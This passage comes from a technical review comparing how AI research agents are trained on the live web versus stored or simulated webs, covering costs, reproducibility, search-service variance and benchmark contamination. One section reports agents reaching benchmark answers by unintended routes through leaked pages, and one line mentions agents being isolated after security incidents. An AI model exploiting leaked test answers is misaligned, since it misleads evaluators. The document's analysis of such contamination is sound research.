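| R1-Searcher | Stored pages | 40.8 | 4.9 | 62.4 |
| Search-R1 | Stored pages | 50.9 | 18.7 | 75.3 |
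| DeepResearcher | Live web | 56.6 | 20.6 | 78.3 |
| ASearcher | Live web | 57.6 | 16.9 | 74.4 |
| WebSailor | Live web | 66.8 | 34.0 | 86.8 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that agents trained on static or simulated pages "consistently underperform" those trained on the live web. The overall scores are consistent with this conclusion, but Search-R1 did about as well as ASearcher on GAIA and Bamboogle.

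I'd be wary of reading the overall scores as a measure of the gap too.

 

Different teams built the agents, using different training questions, rewards and tools. WebSailor was fine-tuned on hard synthetic questions before its reinforcement learning, while Search-R1 was never trained to open pages. ZeroSearch scored 53.9 on Bamboogle but 13.8 on HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, an odd gap that may mean it had trouble with the test's format or tools. The table shows that agents trained with the early substitutes were weaker overall, but it doesn't establish that the substitute pages were the cause.

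### How a stored web can teach the wrong lesson

There are still good reasons to expect a gap from a badly built store, one of which is missing evidence. If a question needs $k$ pages and the store holds each one independently with probability $c$, it holds all of them with probability $c^k$. At $c = 0.9$, that is 73% for a three-page question and 59% for a five-page one.

Suppose the store lacks the chemistry textbook from the honey question. Six of eight attempts search for it properly, fail to find it and say so. The other two guess "six" and happen to be right. GRPO gives each guess an advantage of +1.73 and each careful search one of −0.58, so the update favours guessing. Discarding questions the model never answers correctly wouldn't remove this one, because the lucky guesses make it look solvable. OpenResearcher reports an offline version of the problem, in which the student's accuracy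 collapsed when the gold documents were left out.

A store can also make searching too easy. If it holds little besides the evidence, a search for "honey" might return the textbook chapter first, while the same search on the live web would bring up recipes and shops. An agent trained in such a store can learn that one vague query is enough and that the top result is usually right.

Wikipedia has plenty of distracting pages, but unlike the wider web, it normally has one article per subject in a standard layout, and its editors try to resolve contradictions. An agent that reads only Wikipedia gets little practice at choosing between sources that disagree or finding a figure on a badly organised page. While developing DR Tulu 2, Chen and colleagues held the training questions fixed and found that adding pages from the wider web gave better results than using a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.

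### Building a web around the questions

DR-Anything, the framework behind DR Tulu 2, creates the questions and the store together:

1. Developers supply a collection of documents, such as financial filings, and as few as 100 seeds. According to Ai2, these can be names, facts or documents that users have clicked on.
2. A research agent explores the collection from each seed and gathers information that the agent in training won't be given.
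3. From this information, it writes a question and a verifier, which sets out how to grade the answer.
4. The framework predicts the queries that an agent would probably send when trying to answer the question.
5. It sends those queries to the real web once and saves the results.
6. A local search engine then serves the saved pages along with the original documents.

Each question is based on documents in the collection, so its evidence should be in the store. The predicted queries add distracting pages. For each query, the framework saves the top ten results from the live web, including irrelevant pages, according to WATTBA's *Nagebootst internet kan het trainen van AI-onderzoeksagents veel goedkoper maken* (2026), a Dutch news report. For the honey question, a predicted query such as "density of honey at 25C" would bring in the general reference sites with the wrong figures, so the agent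 would still have to learn to add the textbook's title to its query.

The local search engine uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages by the words they share with the query:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d)+k_1\big(1-b+b\,|d|/L\big)}$$

Here $f(w,d)$ is the number of times the word $w$ appears on page $d$, $|d|$ is the length of the page, $L$ is the average page length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. $\text{IDF}(w)$ gives more weight to rare words and is roughly the logarithm of the total number of pages divided by the number that contain the word. In a store of 100,000 pages, a word found on 100 of them has a weight of about 6.9, ten times that of a word found on half of them. Each repeat of a word on a page adds less to the score than the one before. With $k_1 = 1.2$ and a page of average length, one appearance counts as 1 and ten count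 as about 2.

BM25 is fast, but it matches words instead of meanings. A search for the "specific gravity" of honey could miss a page that gives its "density".

Ai2 reports $17.52 in search fees for simulation, compared with $4,548 for the live web. WATTBA notes that the $17.52 includes the searches needed to build the store. At Serper's price of $1 per 1,000 searches, the two sums would pay for about 17,500 and 4.5 million searches, so each search bought in advance replaced about 260 live ones. The fees don't cover computing time for the local search engine or for the agent that explores the documents and writes the questions.

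The average wait per rollout fell from 186 seconds to 0.8. For a rollout with 100 searches, that would be 8 milliseconds per search instead of nearly two seconds. Chen and colleagues describe throughput as "unbounded" because no outside rate limit applies. A local search engine still has a maximum speed, but the team can raise it by adding machines.

### What DR Tulu 2 learned

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B using only reinforcement learning. In each attempt, the agent could make up to 150 tool calls and use a context of up to 128,000 tokens. It could search, and it could also read pages through a terminal with commands such as `grep`, which finds lines containing a given string, and `head`, which shows the first few lines. It used no separate model to summarise pages.

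The most important test compared versions of the model on the live web. The untrained model averaged 27.5 on three benchmarks, the model trained on the live web averaged 35.4, and the model trained in simulation averaged 38.2.

The gap, as defined above, is −2.8 points. This doesn't establish that simulation is better, because the standard error of the difference would be about four points if each benchmark had 100 questions. With that standard error, a true gap of more than about five points in favour of live training would be unlikely, and the gain over the untrained model is much larger than five points.

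The result applies to this kind of store, whose builders had already queried the live web for what an agent would see. It doesn't carry over to every large collection of documents. According to the paper, agents trained on ready-made collections often do worse than those trained with live search.

After the general web environment, the team trained the model on science and then finance. Its average score kept rising, including on benchmarks outside the new subjects. The final model scored 44.6% on BrowseComp and 57.8% on FinSearchComp, a test of financial research. It averaged 49.3 across ten benchmarks, compared with 39.6 for Tongyi DeepResearch, the strongest earlier open agent. Some of that lead may come from the newer starting model, so the lead is weaker evidence for simulation than the three-way comparison.

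The model seems to have learned to search instead of memorising facts. WATTBA reports that it averaged 7.9 on nine benchmarks without search and 48.8 with it. OpenAI's much larger GPT-6.1 Sol scored 37.3 without search and 65.7 with it.

### Other direct comparisons

Three other papers compare live practice with a substitute. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) describes an agent that works with images as well as text. *SearchGym* (2026) reports scores for two versions of ASearcher, one trained locally and the other on the web. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses simulated search results whose content the developers can control, and tests the agent on WideSearch, where it must collect many separate facts.

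| Agent | Substitute | Test | After live practice | After practice on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMMSearchAgent | Stored Wikipedia | Average of five benchmarks | 1.88 points higher | Over 96% of the live-trained score |
| ASearcher | Local search | GAIA | 38.8 | 26.2 |
| ASearcher | Local search | xbench-DeepSearch | 32.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Simulated results | WideSearch | 45.6 | 50.3 |

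ProMMSearchAgent's comparison is the best controlled of these, because the two versions had identical settings apart from the search tool. Training locally was also 13 times as fast, taking 457 seconds compared with 6,018 for live search. However, each version made only one pass through the training data, and a small gap could grow or disappear with more passes.

The paper attributes the small gap to its reward, which scores steps in the search process. It argues that this teaches a way of searching that works with any search engine. That may be right, but both versions had the same reward, so comparing them can't test the explanation. A test would need another pair of agents rewarded only for the final answer.

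ASearcher's local and web versions solved 70 and 72 of 203 questions, respectively, across two benchmarks, but each did better on one of them. These are pass@4 scores, so a question counts as solved if any of four attempts gets it right. On GAIA, the local version solved 27 of 103 questions and the web version solved 40. On xbench-DeepSearch, the local version solved 43 of 100 and the web version solved 32. The two benchmarks may favor different habits, but each difference is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain a good part of the split.

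*SearchGym* also trained its own seven-billion-parameter agent in a local environment. The agent scored 42.7 on GAIA and 49.0 on xbench-DeepSearch, ahead of the web-trained ASearcher on both. The paper presents this as evidence that simulation is the better method, but the two agents differ in more than their training environment. The locally trained ASearcher scored poorly on GAIA, which suggests that local environments vary widely in quality.

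### Can a worse search engine train a better searcher?

In Qwen-AgentWorld, an agent trained on a simulated web opened more pages than one trained on the live web. At the start of training, the agent made about five searches and opened 2.5 pages per attempt. Both versions came to make about 3.5 searches, but the number of pages opened rose to 4.0 for the version trained in simulation and fell to 1.5 for the one trained on the live web.

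The developers deliberately left details out of their simulated search results, so the agent trained on them could only get a complete answer by opening pages. Real search results often contained enough information, and the live-trained agent learned to rely on them.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* argues that simulation can therefore train particular skills better than the real web does. The WideSearch scores support that, but less strongly than the 4.7-point lead suggests, because where the two training curves overlap, the simulated run only matches or slightly exceeds the live one. The simulation-trained agent also makes about 7.5 calls per attempt instead of 5, and the extra reading may be wasted on a simple question.

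In DR Tulu 2, Chen and colleagues report a similar finding about the retriever, the component that finds pages for a query. The agent trained with a weaker retriever searched more persistently and scored higher on the live web than the one trained with a stronger "dense" retriever, which compares meanings.

A simple model shows why this could happen. Suppose each search independently has a chance $s$ of finding the page the agent needs. The chance of finding it within $k$ searches is then $1-(1-s)^k$.

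| | Chance per search | Within 3 searches | Within 10 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger retriever | 60% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| Weaker retriever | 20% | 49% | 89% |

Continuing from three searches to ten raises the chance of success by six percentage points with the stronger retriever and by 40 with the weaker one. Training with the weaker retriever therefore gives GRPO a much stronger signal to favour persistent attempts. This persistence helps on the live web, where the needed page may be hard to find.

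This must have a limit. At $s = 1\%$, even ten searches would find the page less than 10% of the time, and about 45% of groups of eight such attempts would contain no success. The best retriever for training probably requires effort but still allows that effort to succeed, and how good it should be will change as the model improves.

This complicates the aim of making a stored web as realistic as possible. Withholding details from search results and using a poor retriever are both unrealistic, yet both seem to have helped. Missing evidence also makes the environment harder, but it does harm because the agent can't find that evidence even by searching better.

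### Seventy-three million tool calls

LiteResearcher used a much larger store, with about 32 million pages from more than a million domains. Li and colleagues had a language model write questions from Wikipedia and BBC News articles. One question was how many stations there were when the southeast section of Edmonton's Valley Line opened in November 2023. They then deleted the article each question came from, so that the agent would have to find the fact elsewhere. They also searched the live web for related pages and added those to the store.

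Deleting the source prevents an easy shortcut but may remove the only page with the answer. To guard against this, the team had the current model attempt every question eight times before each stage of training and kept the questions it answered correctly one to seven times. This removes most impossible questions, though a lucky guess can still let one through.

To keep searches fast, the store has one entry per page, based on the page's title and a summary, instead of splitting the page into many passages. A search takes about 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.5 for Serper, and opening a page takes about 0.17 seconds, compared with 7.9 for Jina's page reader.

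The full run made 45.8 million searches and opened pages 27.4 million times. It lasted a little over 700 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, so each rollout averaged roughly 100 calls. Li and colleagues estimate that commercial services would have charged between $59,000 and $243,000, depending mostly on the search provider.

They put their own cost at zero, which excludes the hardware and the work of filling the store. Fetching all 32 million pages through Jina, at their assumed price of about $0.50 per 1,000 pages, would have cost around $16,000. The actual cost could be much lower, since Wikipedia can be downloaded for free. Building a store this size is still a large project for a small group, while DR-Anything's store needed only $17.52 worth of searches.

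The four-billion-parameter agent scored 55.6 on GAIA after fine-tuning on trajectories from its teacher, Tongyi DeepResearch. Reinforcement learning on the stored web then raised its score to 71.3, about the same as the teacher's 70.9. The test used live search, and the 15.7-point gain is about 2.4 standard errors, so the training transferred to the live web.

Li and colleagues don't establish whether live training would have done as well. They base their claim that local training "matches or exceeds" online training on a comparison with AgentCPM-Explore, a live-trained agent of the same size, which their agent beats on all eight benchmarks. But another group built AgentCPM-Explore with different data, and the training questions alone can make a big difference. In one LiteResearcher experiment, adding the team's synthetic questions to an existing set raised the GAIA score from 58.7 to 66.8.

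Some forms of training were still unstable when the pages didn't change. When the team reused each batch of rollouts for several updates, rewards rose quickly at first and later declined, whereas they kept improving with one update per batch. This fits the earlier collapses on stored Wikipedia.

Some teams use a stored web only to try out reinforcement learning methods before training on the live one. REDSearcher built a local environment for quick, cheap experiments, much as WebSailor-V2 and Tongyi DeepResearch did with stored Wikipedia pages. An agent trained in the store doesn't have to work well on the live web, as long as the methods rank in the same order in both. That ranking could be wrong for a method that copes well with timeouts, because it would gain no advantage in a store that never has any.

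### What the substitutes leave out

Developers still needed the live web to build all the large stores described here. DR-Anything also has to predict the agent's searches, and those predictions may become outdated during training. A model that learns to write more precise queries may start searching for pages that aren't in the store. The store would then return poor results for a good query, and the agent could learn to go back to its less precise queries. Developers could reduce the problem by recording queries that find little and periodically fetching results for them, which would cost about a dollar per thousand queries.

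Recent events are harder to cover. LiteResearcher's filter rejects questions that use words such as "latest" or "currently" without giving a date. This keeps the reference answers correct, but it gives the agent little practice at noticing that a page is out of date or that a newer report contradicts it. Developers could store dated versions of the same page and tell the agent what day to assume it is, which would at least let it practise choosing the right version.

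Stored text also has no search forms, buttons or accounts to log in to. Live training doesn't automatically provide these either, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their live-trained agent could only search and read. Agents that have to operate websites, like those in OpenWebRL, need either the real sites or working copies, and a working copy is much harder to build than a saved page.

Security concerns now give some developers a reason to build such copies, apart from saving on search fees. After security incidents involving its agents, OpenAI decided to train its frontier models without internet access and built a large fake internet for them, according to *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents* (Pearl, 2026).

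## Can other researchers reproduce the results?

A group with a copy of DR Tulu 2's stored web can train a new model on the same pages that Chen and colleagues used. Nobody can do that for an agent trained on the live web, because the pages and search rankings have since changed. But most groups test their agents on the live web however they trained them, so using a stored web for training doesn't make their test results reproducible.

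"Reproducing a result" can mean:

- running the same training again and getting the same model;
- following the same recipe and getting a model that performs about as well;
- testing the released weights and getting the same score.

These aims require different things to stay fixed.

| | Same training | Similar model | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Identical training questions | Similar training questions | Identical test questions |
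| Trajectories | Identical, if training is offline | Similar | Not needed |
| Code | Identical training code | The same method | Identical agent and scoring code |
| Search service | Identical results, if training is online | Similar quality | Identical results |
| Page contents | Identical, if training is online | Similar | Identical |
| Page summariser | Same model, if training is online | Similar quality | Same model |
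| Judge model | Same model, if training is online | Similar quality | Same model |
| Random seeds | Identical | Any | Identical, or an average over many runs |

Offline training makes an exact rerun much easier. OffSeeker's trajectories already contain the search results and page summaries, and its preference pairs record which attempt the evaluator preferred, so a rerun needs none of the services that produced them. Results can still differ slightly because rounding varies across GPUs and software versions.

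When an agent trains online on the live web, one changed search result can lead it to send a different query. The rest of that rollout then differs, and so do its reward and the update to the model. Other researchers can realistically hope only to get a similar model, and checking whether they do takes a lot of compute. Repeating DR Tulu's final run, for example, would take about 27,000 GPU-hours.

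### What developers have released

Zhou and colleagues compared what eight earlier projects had released. Seven had released weights, but only ASearcher had released a training script, and only WebDancer and DeepDive had released any trajectories. The first eight rows of the table below come from that comparison, and the other four come from the projects' own accounts.

| Project | Weights | Training code | Training questions | Trajectories |
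|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | Yes | No | None listed | None listed |
| WebDancer | Yes | No | 200 | 200 |
| WebSailor | Yes | No | 20 | None listed |
| WebShaper | Yes | No | 500 | None listed |
| WebExplorer | Yes | No | 100 | None listed |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Yes | No | None listed | None listed |
| DeepDive | No | No | 3,200 | 858 |
| ASearcher | Yes | Yes | 35,000 | None listed |
| OffSeeker | Yes | Yes | 66,000 | 33,000, plus 21,000 preference pairs |
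| OpenResearcher | Yes | Pipeline for producing trajectories | About 6,000 | Over 97,000 |
| QUEST | Yes | Yes | 8,000 | Not listed separately |
| DR Tulu 2 | Yes | Yes | Included with its stored web | None used |

Some older releases include only a sample of the training data, so outsiders can test the model but can't retrain it. WebExplorer's developers, for example, published 100 questions but had fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 examples before reinforcement learning began.

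The comparison leaves out MiroVerse, a dataset from MiroMind with roughly 60,000 questions and some partial trajectories. OpenResearcher's questions came from it, but Li and colleagues generated every trajectory again because the pages in the original ones didn't always support the answer and many of the searches were short or degenerate. Publishing trajectories therefore doesn't guarantee that other researchers can use them.

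OffSeeker, OpenResearcher and OpenSeeker each claim to be the first fully open project of some kind. OpenSeeker defines "fully open" as releasing the model and its data. OpenResearcher's release also includes the local search engine and its documents, so other groups can generate new trajectories under the same conditions.

QUEST is an open release that still depends on closed models. Xie and colleagues released their models, data and training scripts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tasks and grading criteria, and GPT-5 wrote the programs that score many of the answers. QUEST also uses GPT-5-mini to condense its notes when a long search fills its context. Anyone can retrain QUEST on the published tasks, but making new tasks the same way requires models that their owners may change or withdraw.

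Among releases for online training, DR Tulu 2's is the most complete, since it includes the stored environments as well as the weights and training code. Ai2 published it on 1 December 2026, so other groups have had little time to try repeating the run.

### Same weights, different scores

Getting the same score from the same weights seems the easiest of the three aims. WebExplorer-8B is a useful test because its weights are public and two papers report its scores. Li and colleagues list the model as a baseline in the WebSailor-V2 paper, probably using figures from WebExplorer's developers. Zhou and colleagues ran the model themselves.

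| Benchmark | Listed in the WebSailor-V2 paper | Zhou and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 12.4 |
| GAIA | 50.0 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp | 15.7 | 14.6 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 53.7 | 53.0 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 32.0 | 31.8 |

Four of the five pairs are close. Part of the remaining difference may come from averaging. The listed figures are probably averages over several runs, because a single run can't score exactly 50.0 on GAIA's 103 text-only questions or 53.7 on xbench-DeepSearch's 100 questions. Zhou and colleagues' figures are consistent with single runs that had 49 correct answers on GAIA and 53 on xbench-DeepSearch.

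The gap on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to explain. The 4.9-point difference would be more than four standard errors if both groups used all of the roughly 2,000 text-only questions, but only about two if each used a sample of 500. The groups may also have used different judges, tool limits or page summarisers. A generally worse search service seems less likely, since it should have lowered the BrowseComp scores too. Neither paper gives enough detail to decide between the other explanations.

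OffSeeker scored higher in its paper's test of context length than in the main results, by 4.8 points on GAIA and 3.4 on BrowseComp-ZH. Both gaps are smaller than one standard error, so chance could explain them. The search results may also have changed between the tests, or the tests may have used different settings. The number of BrowseComp-ZH questions did differ slightly. The scores in the context test, 3.48% and 29.97%, match 10 and 86 correct answers out of 287 questions, while the benchmark has 289. The two missing questions can't account for the gap, because the main score of 26.6% corresponds to only 77 correct answers.

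### How much comes from search, and how much from chance?

DR Tulu's developers repeated 100 Google queries and compared the order of the results. When they reran them almost immediately, an average of 5.64 of the top ten results were in the same position. After a week, the average was 2.93. An agent that usually opens the first result may therefore read a different page even when the list contains nearly the same pages.

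The agent's own randomness also affects reproducibility. The same team ran GPT-4.1 twice on 300 questions, and 29.3% of its final answers differed. Judging was much steadier. Two gradings of the same set of attempts gave 67.67% and 66.33%, a difference of four questions. *ModalSearcher* (2026), which describes an agent that searches with both images and text, also reports that rerunning the agent generally changed scores more than rerunning the judge, based on five repeats of each.

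Changing the search provider can change how an agent reaches its answers with little effect on its score. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested the same GPT-5.4 agent on 100 hard questions with each of three search services.

| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions whose first search showed evidence for the answer | 24 | 12 | 9 |
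| Questions on which the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |

The near-tie doesn't prove that the services are equally good, because the 95% intervals include differences of up to about ten questions. The agent also succeeded on different questions with different services. It answered 44 questions correctly in at least one of the three runs, although three runs with one service would also have raised the total above 26.

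Brave's search results contained much more text than Firecrawl's, so the agent could more often find evidence without opening a page. A model trained with Brave might therefore learn to open fewer pages than one trained with Firecrawl, even if the two services gave it similar rewards. Someone who follows a training recipe but uses a different search service might not reproduce the original agent's behaviour.

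The effect of changing search providers can also depend on the model. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of research questions about Korea, replacing Perplexity's search service with Exa's lowered one model's accuracy by 12 points and raised another's by 3. If a benchmark allows any search service, the ranking of two similar agents could therefore depend on which service each one uses.

Other parts of the set-up besides search can also change a score. *Bathys* (2026), on another search agent, lists prompts, retry rules, tool limits and the way software shortens a long context, and recommends treating a score as a measurement of the model and its software together. On this view, WebExplorer-8B has a separate correct score on Humanity's Last Exam for each set-up.

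*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) suggests two inexpensive precautions for its own benchmark: test all the agents within a short period, and publish the raw search results with the agents' answers. Saved results let others check what an agent saw, but they are less useful for testing a new agent, because even the same agent may phrase a query differently on its next run, and the log will have no results for the new wording.

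### Fixing the pages

A searchable collection avoids that problem because it can answer new queries. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, built one for BrowseComp in several steps:

1. They gave OpenAI's o3 each of the 1,266 questions with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. It failed on 124.
2. They downloaded the pages and dropped another 137 questions because at least one page was unavailable.
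3. Fourteen students checked whether the pages supported the full answer, and searched for more evidence where they didn't. This took over 400 hours and left 830 questions.
4. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, and the team added the results as distracting pages.

The finished collection has 100,195 documents. For each question, it contains an average of about six documents with evidence and 76 distracting ones. Every group can download the same pages and test agents without paying search fees.

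The collection doesn't include a fixed search engine, however, and the choice makes a big difference. These are some of the results from 2025 with BM25, which matches words, and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares meanings:

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 |

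The bottom three models even finish in reverse order with the better search engine, although the gaps between them are small enough that chance may have played a part. Scores also depend on the agent's tools. In these tests, each search returned only the first 512 tokens of five documents. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the documents containing the answer showed it within that limit. OpenResearcher's agent could open a document and search inside it, so its score of 54.8 isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

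The benchmark also leaves out about a third of BrowseComp's questions, and probably not at random, since questions were more likely to be kept if o3 could find their evidence and the pages were easy to download. A hundred thousand documents are also far easier to search than the whole web, and the agent never encounters blocked pages or recent changes. A high score shows that an agent can search this collection well, but an agent meant for use on the web also needs a live test.

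*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its main scores on saved search results, chosen for their relevance. When the developers tested its eight-billion-parameter model with a live search service instead, the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, stayed at 54.3, while the other five scores fell by between 1.4 and 8.2 points. The paper calls the two sets of results strongly consistent, but a drop of eight points is larger than many of the differences between competing agents.

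### When the answers are on the web

Another weakness of live tests is that an agent may find the test itself online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Tongyi DeepResearch's searches on six medical and scientific question sets. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the agent found a page with both the question and its answer for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%). It answered over 95% of those 507 correctly. In a smaller check, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited such pages for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam.

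Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflates scores by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This estimate is less secure than the examples. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 whose search results showed no sign of a benchmark or exam site, a difference of four points. But the two groups may differ in difficulty, and the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added two points at most. In the same comparison on MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions that showed no sign of contamination.

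Leaked answers seem to have had a small effect on BrowseComp scores so far. Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check found more cases in which the model had reached the answer by an unintended route. The check flagged 11 cases for a version that used several agents. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

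Old scores become harder to reproduce as more benchmark answers leak onto the web. An agent whose weights haven't changed could score higher next year because more people have posted the answers. Developers can block pages known to contain answers, but anyone reproducing their results then has to block the same pages. BrowseComp-Plus avoids new leaks because agents search a fixed set of pages.

Models can also learn answers during training and then use search only to confirm them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tries to limit this with questions that depend less on what models already know. It tested 11 models with identical tools and found lower scores and a different ranking than on the older benchmarks. New questions help measure search ability, but if a benchmark keeps changing its questions, researchers can't use it to check whether an old result still holds.

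### When a search service changes or closes

A search company can change its rankings without notice or stop selling results. Chen and colleagues note that agent developers do not control the cost, limits or behaviour of these services. Microsoft retired its Bing Search API in August 2025, so nobody can now use the original service to rerun tests that relied on it.

Google has also sued SerpApi, a company that collects Google's search results and sells them to developers. Chen, Ma and colleagues used SerpApi to find the distracting pages for BrowseComp-Plus, but the benchmark no longer needs the service because its documents are already in the collection. Live tests are more vulnerable to the loss of a search service. Zhou and colleagues, the OpenResearcher team and *LiveBrowseComp* all used Serper, another company that supplies Google results. If Serper closed, other groups could still download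 the agents' weights, but they would have to test them with another search service and might get different scores.

Training on a stored web is less vulnerable to this kind of change. OpenResearcher and DR Tulu 2 have both released their stored pages, so another group can train on them without a search subscription. That group would need a working search service only to build a new collection or to test its agent on the live web.
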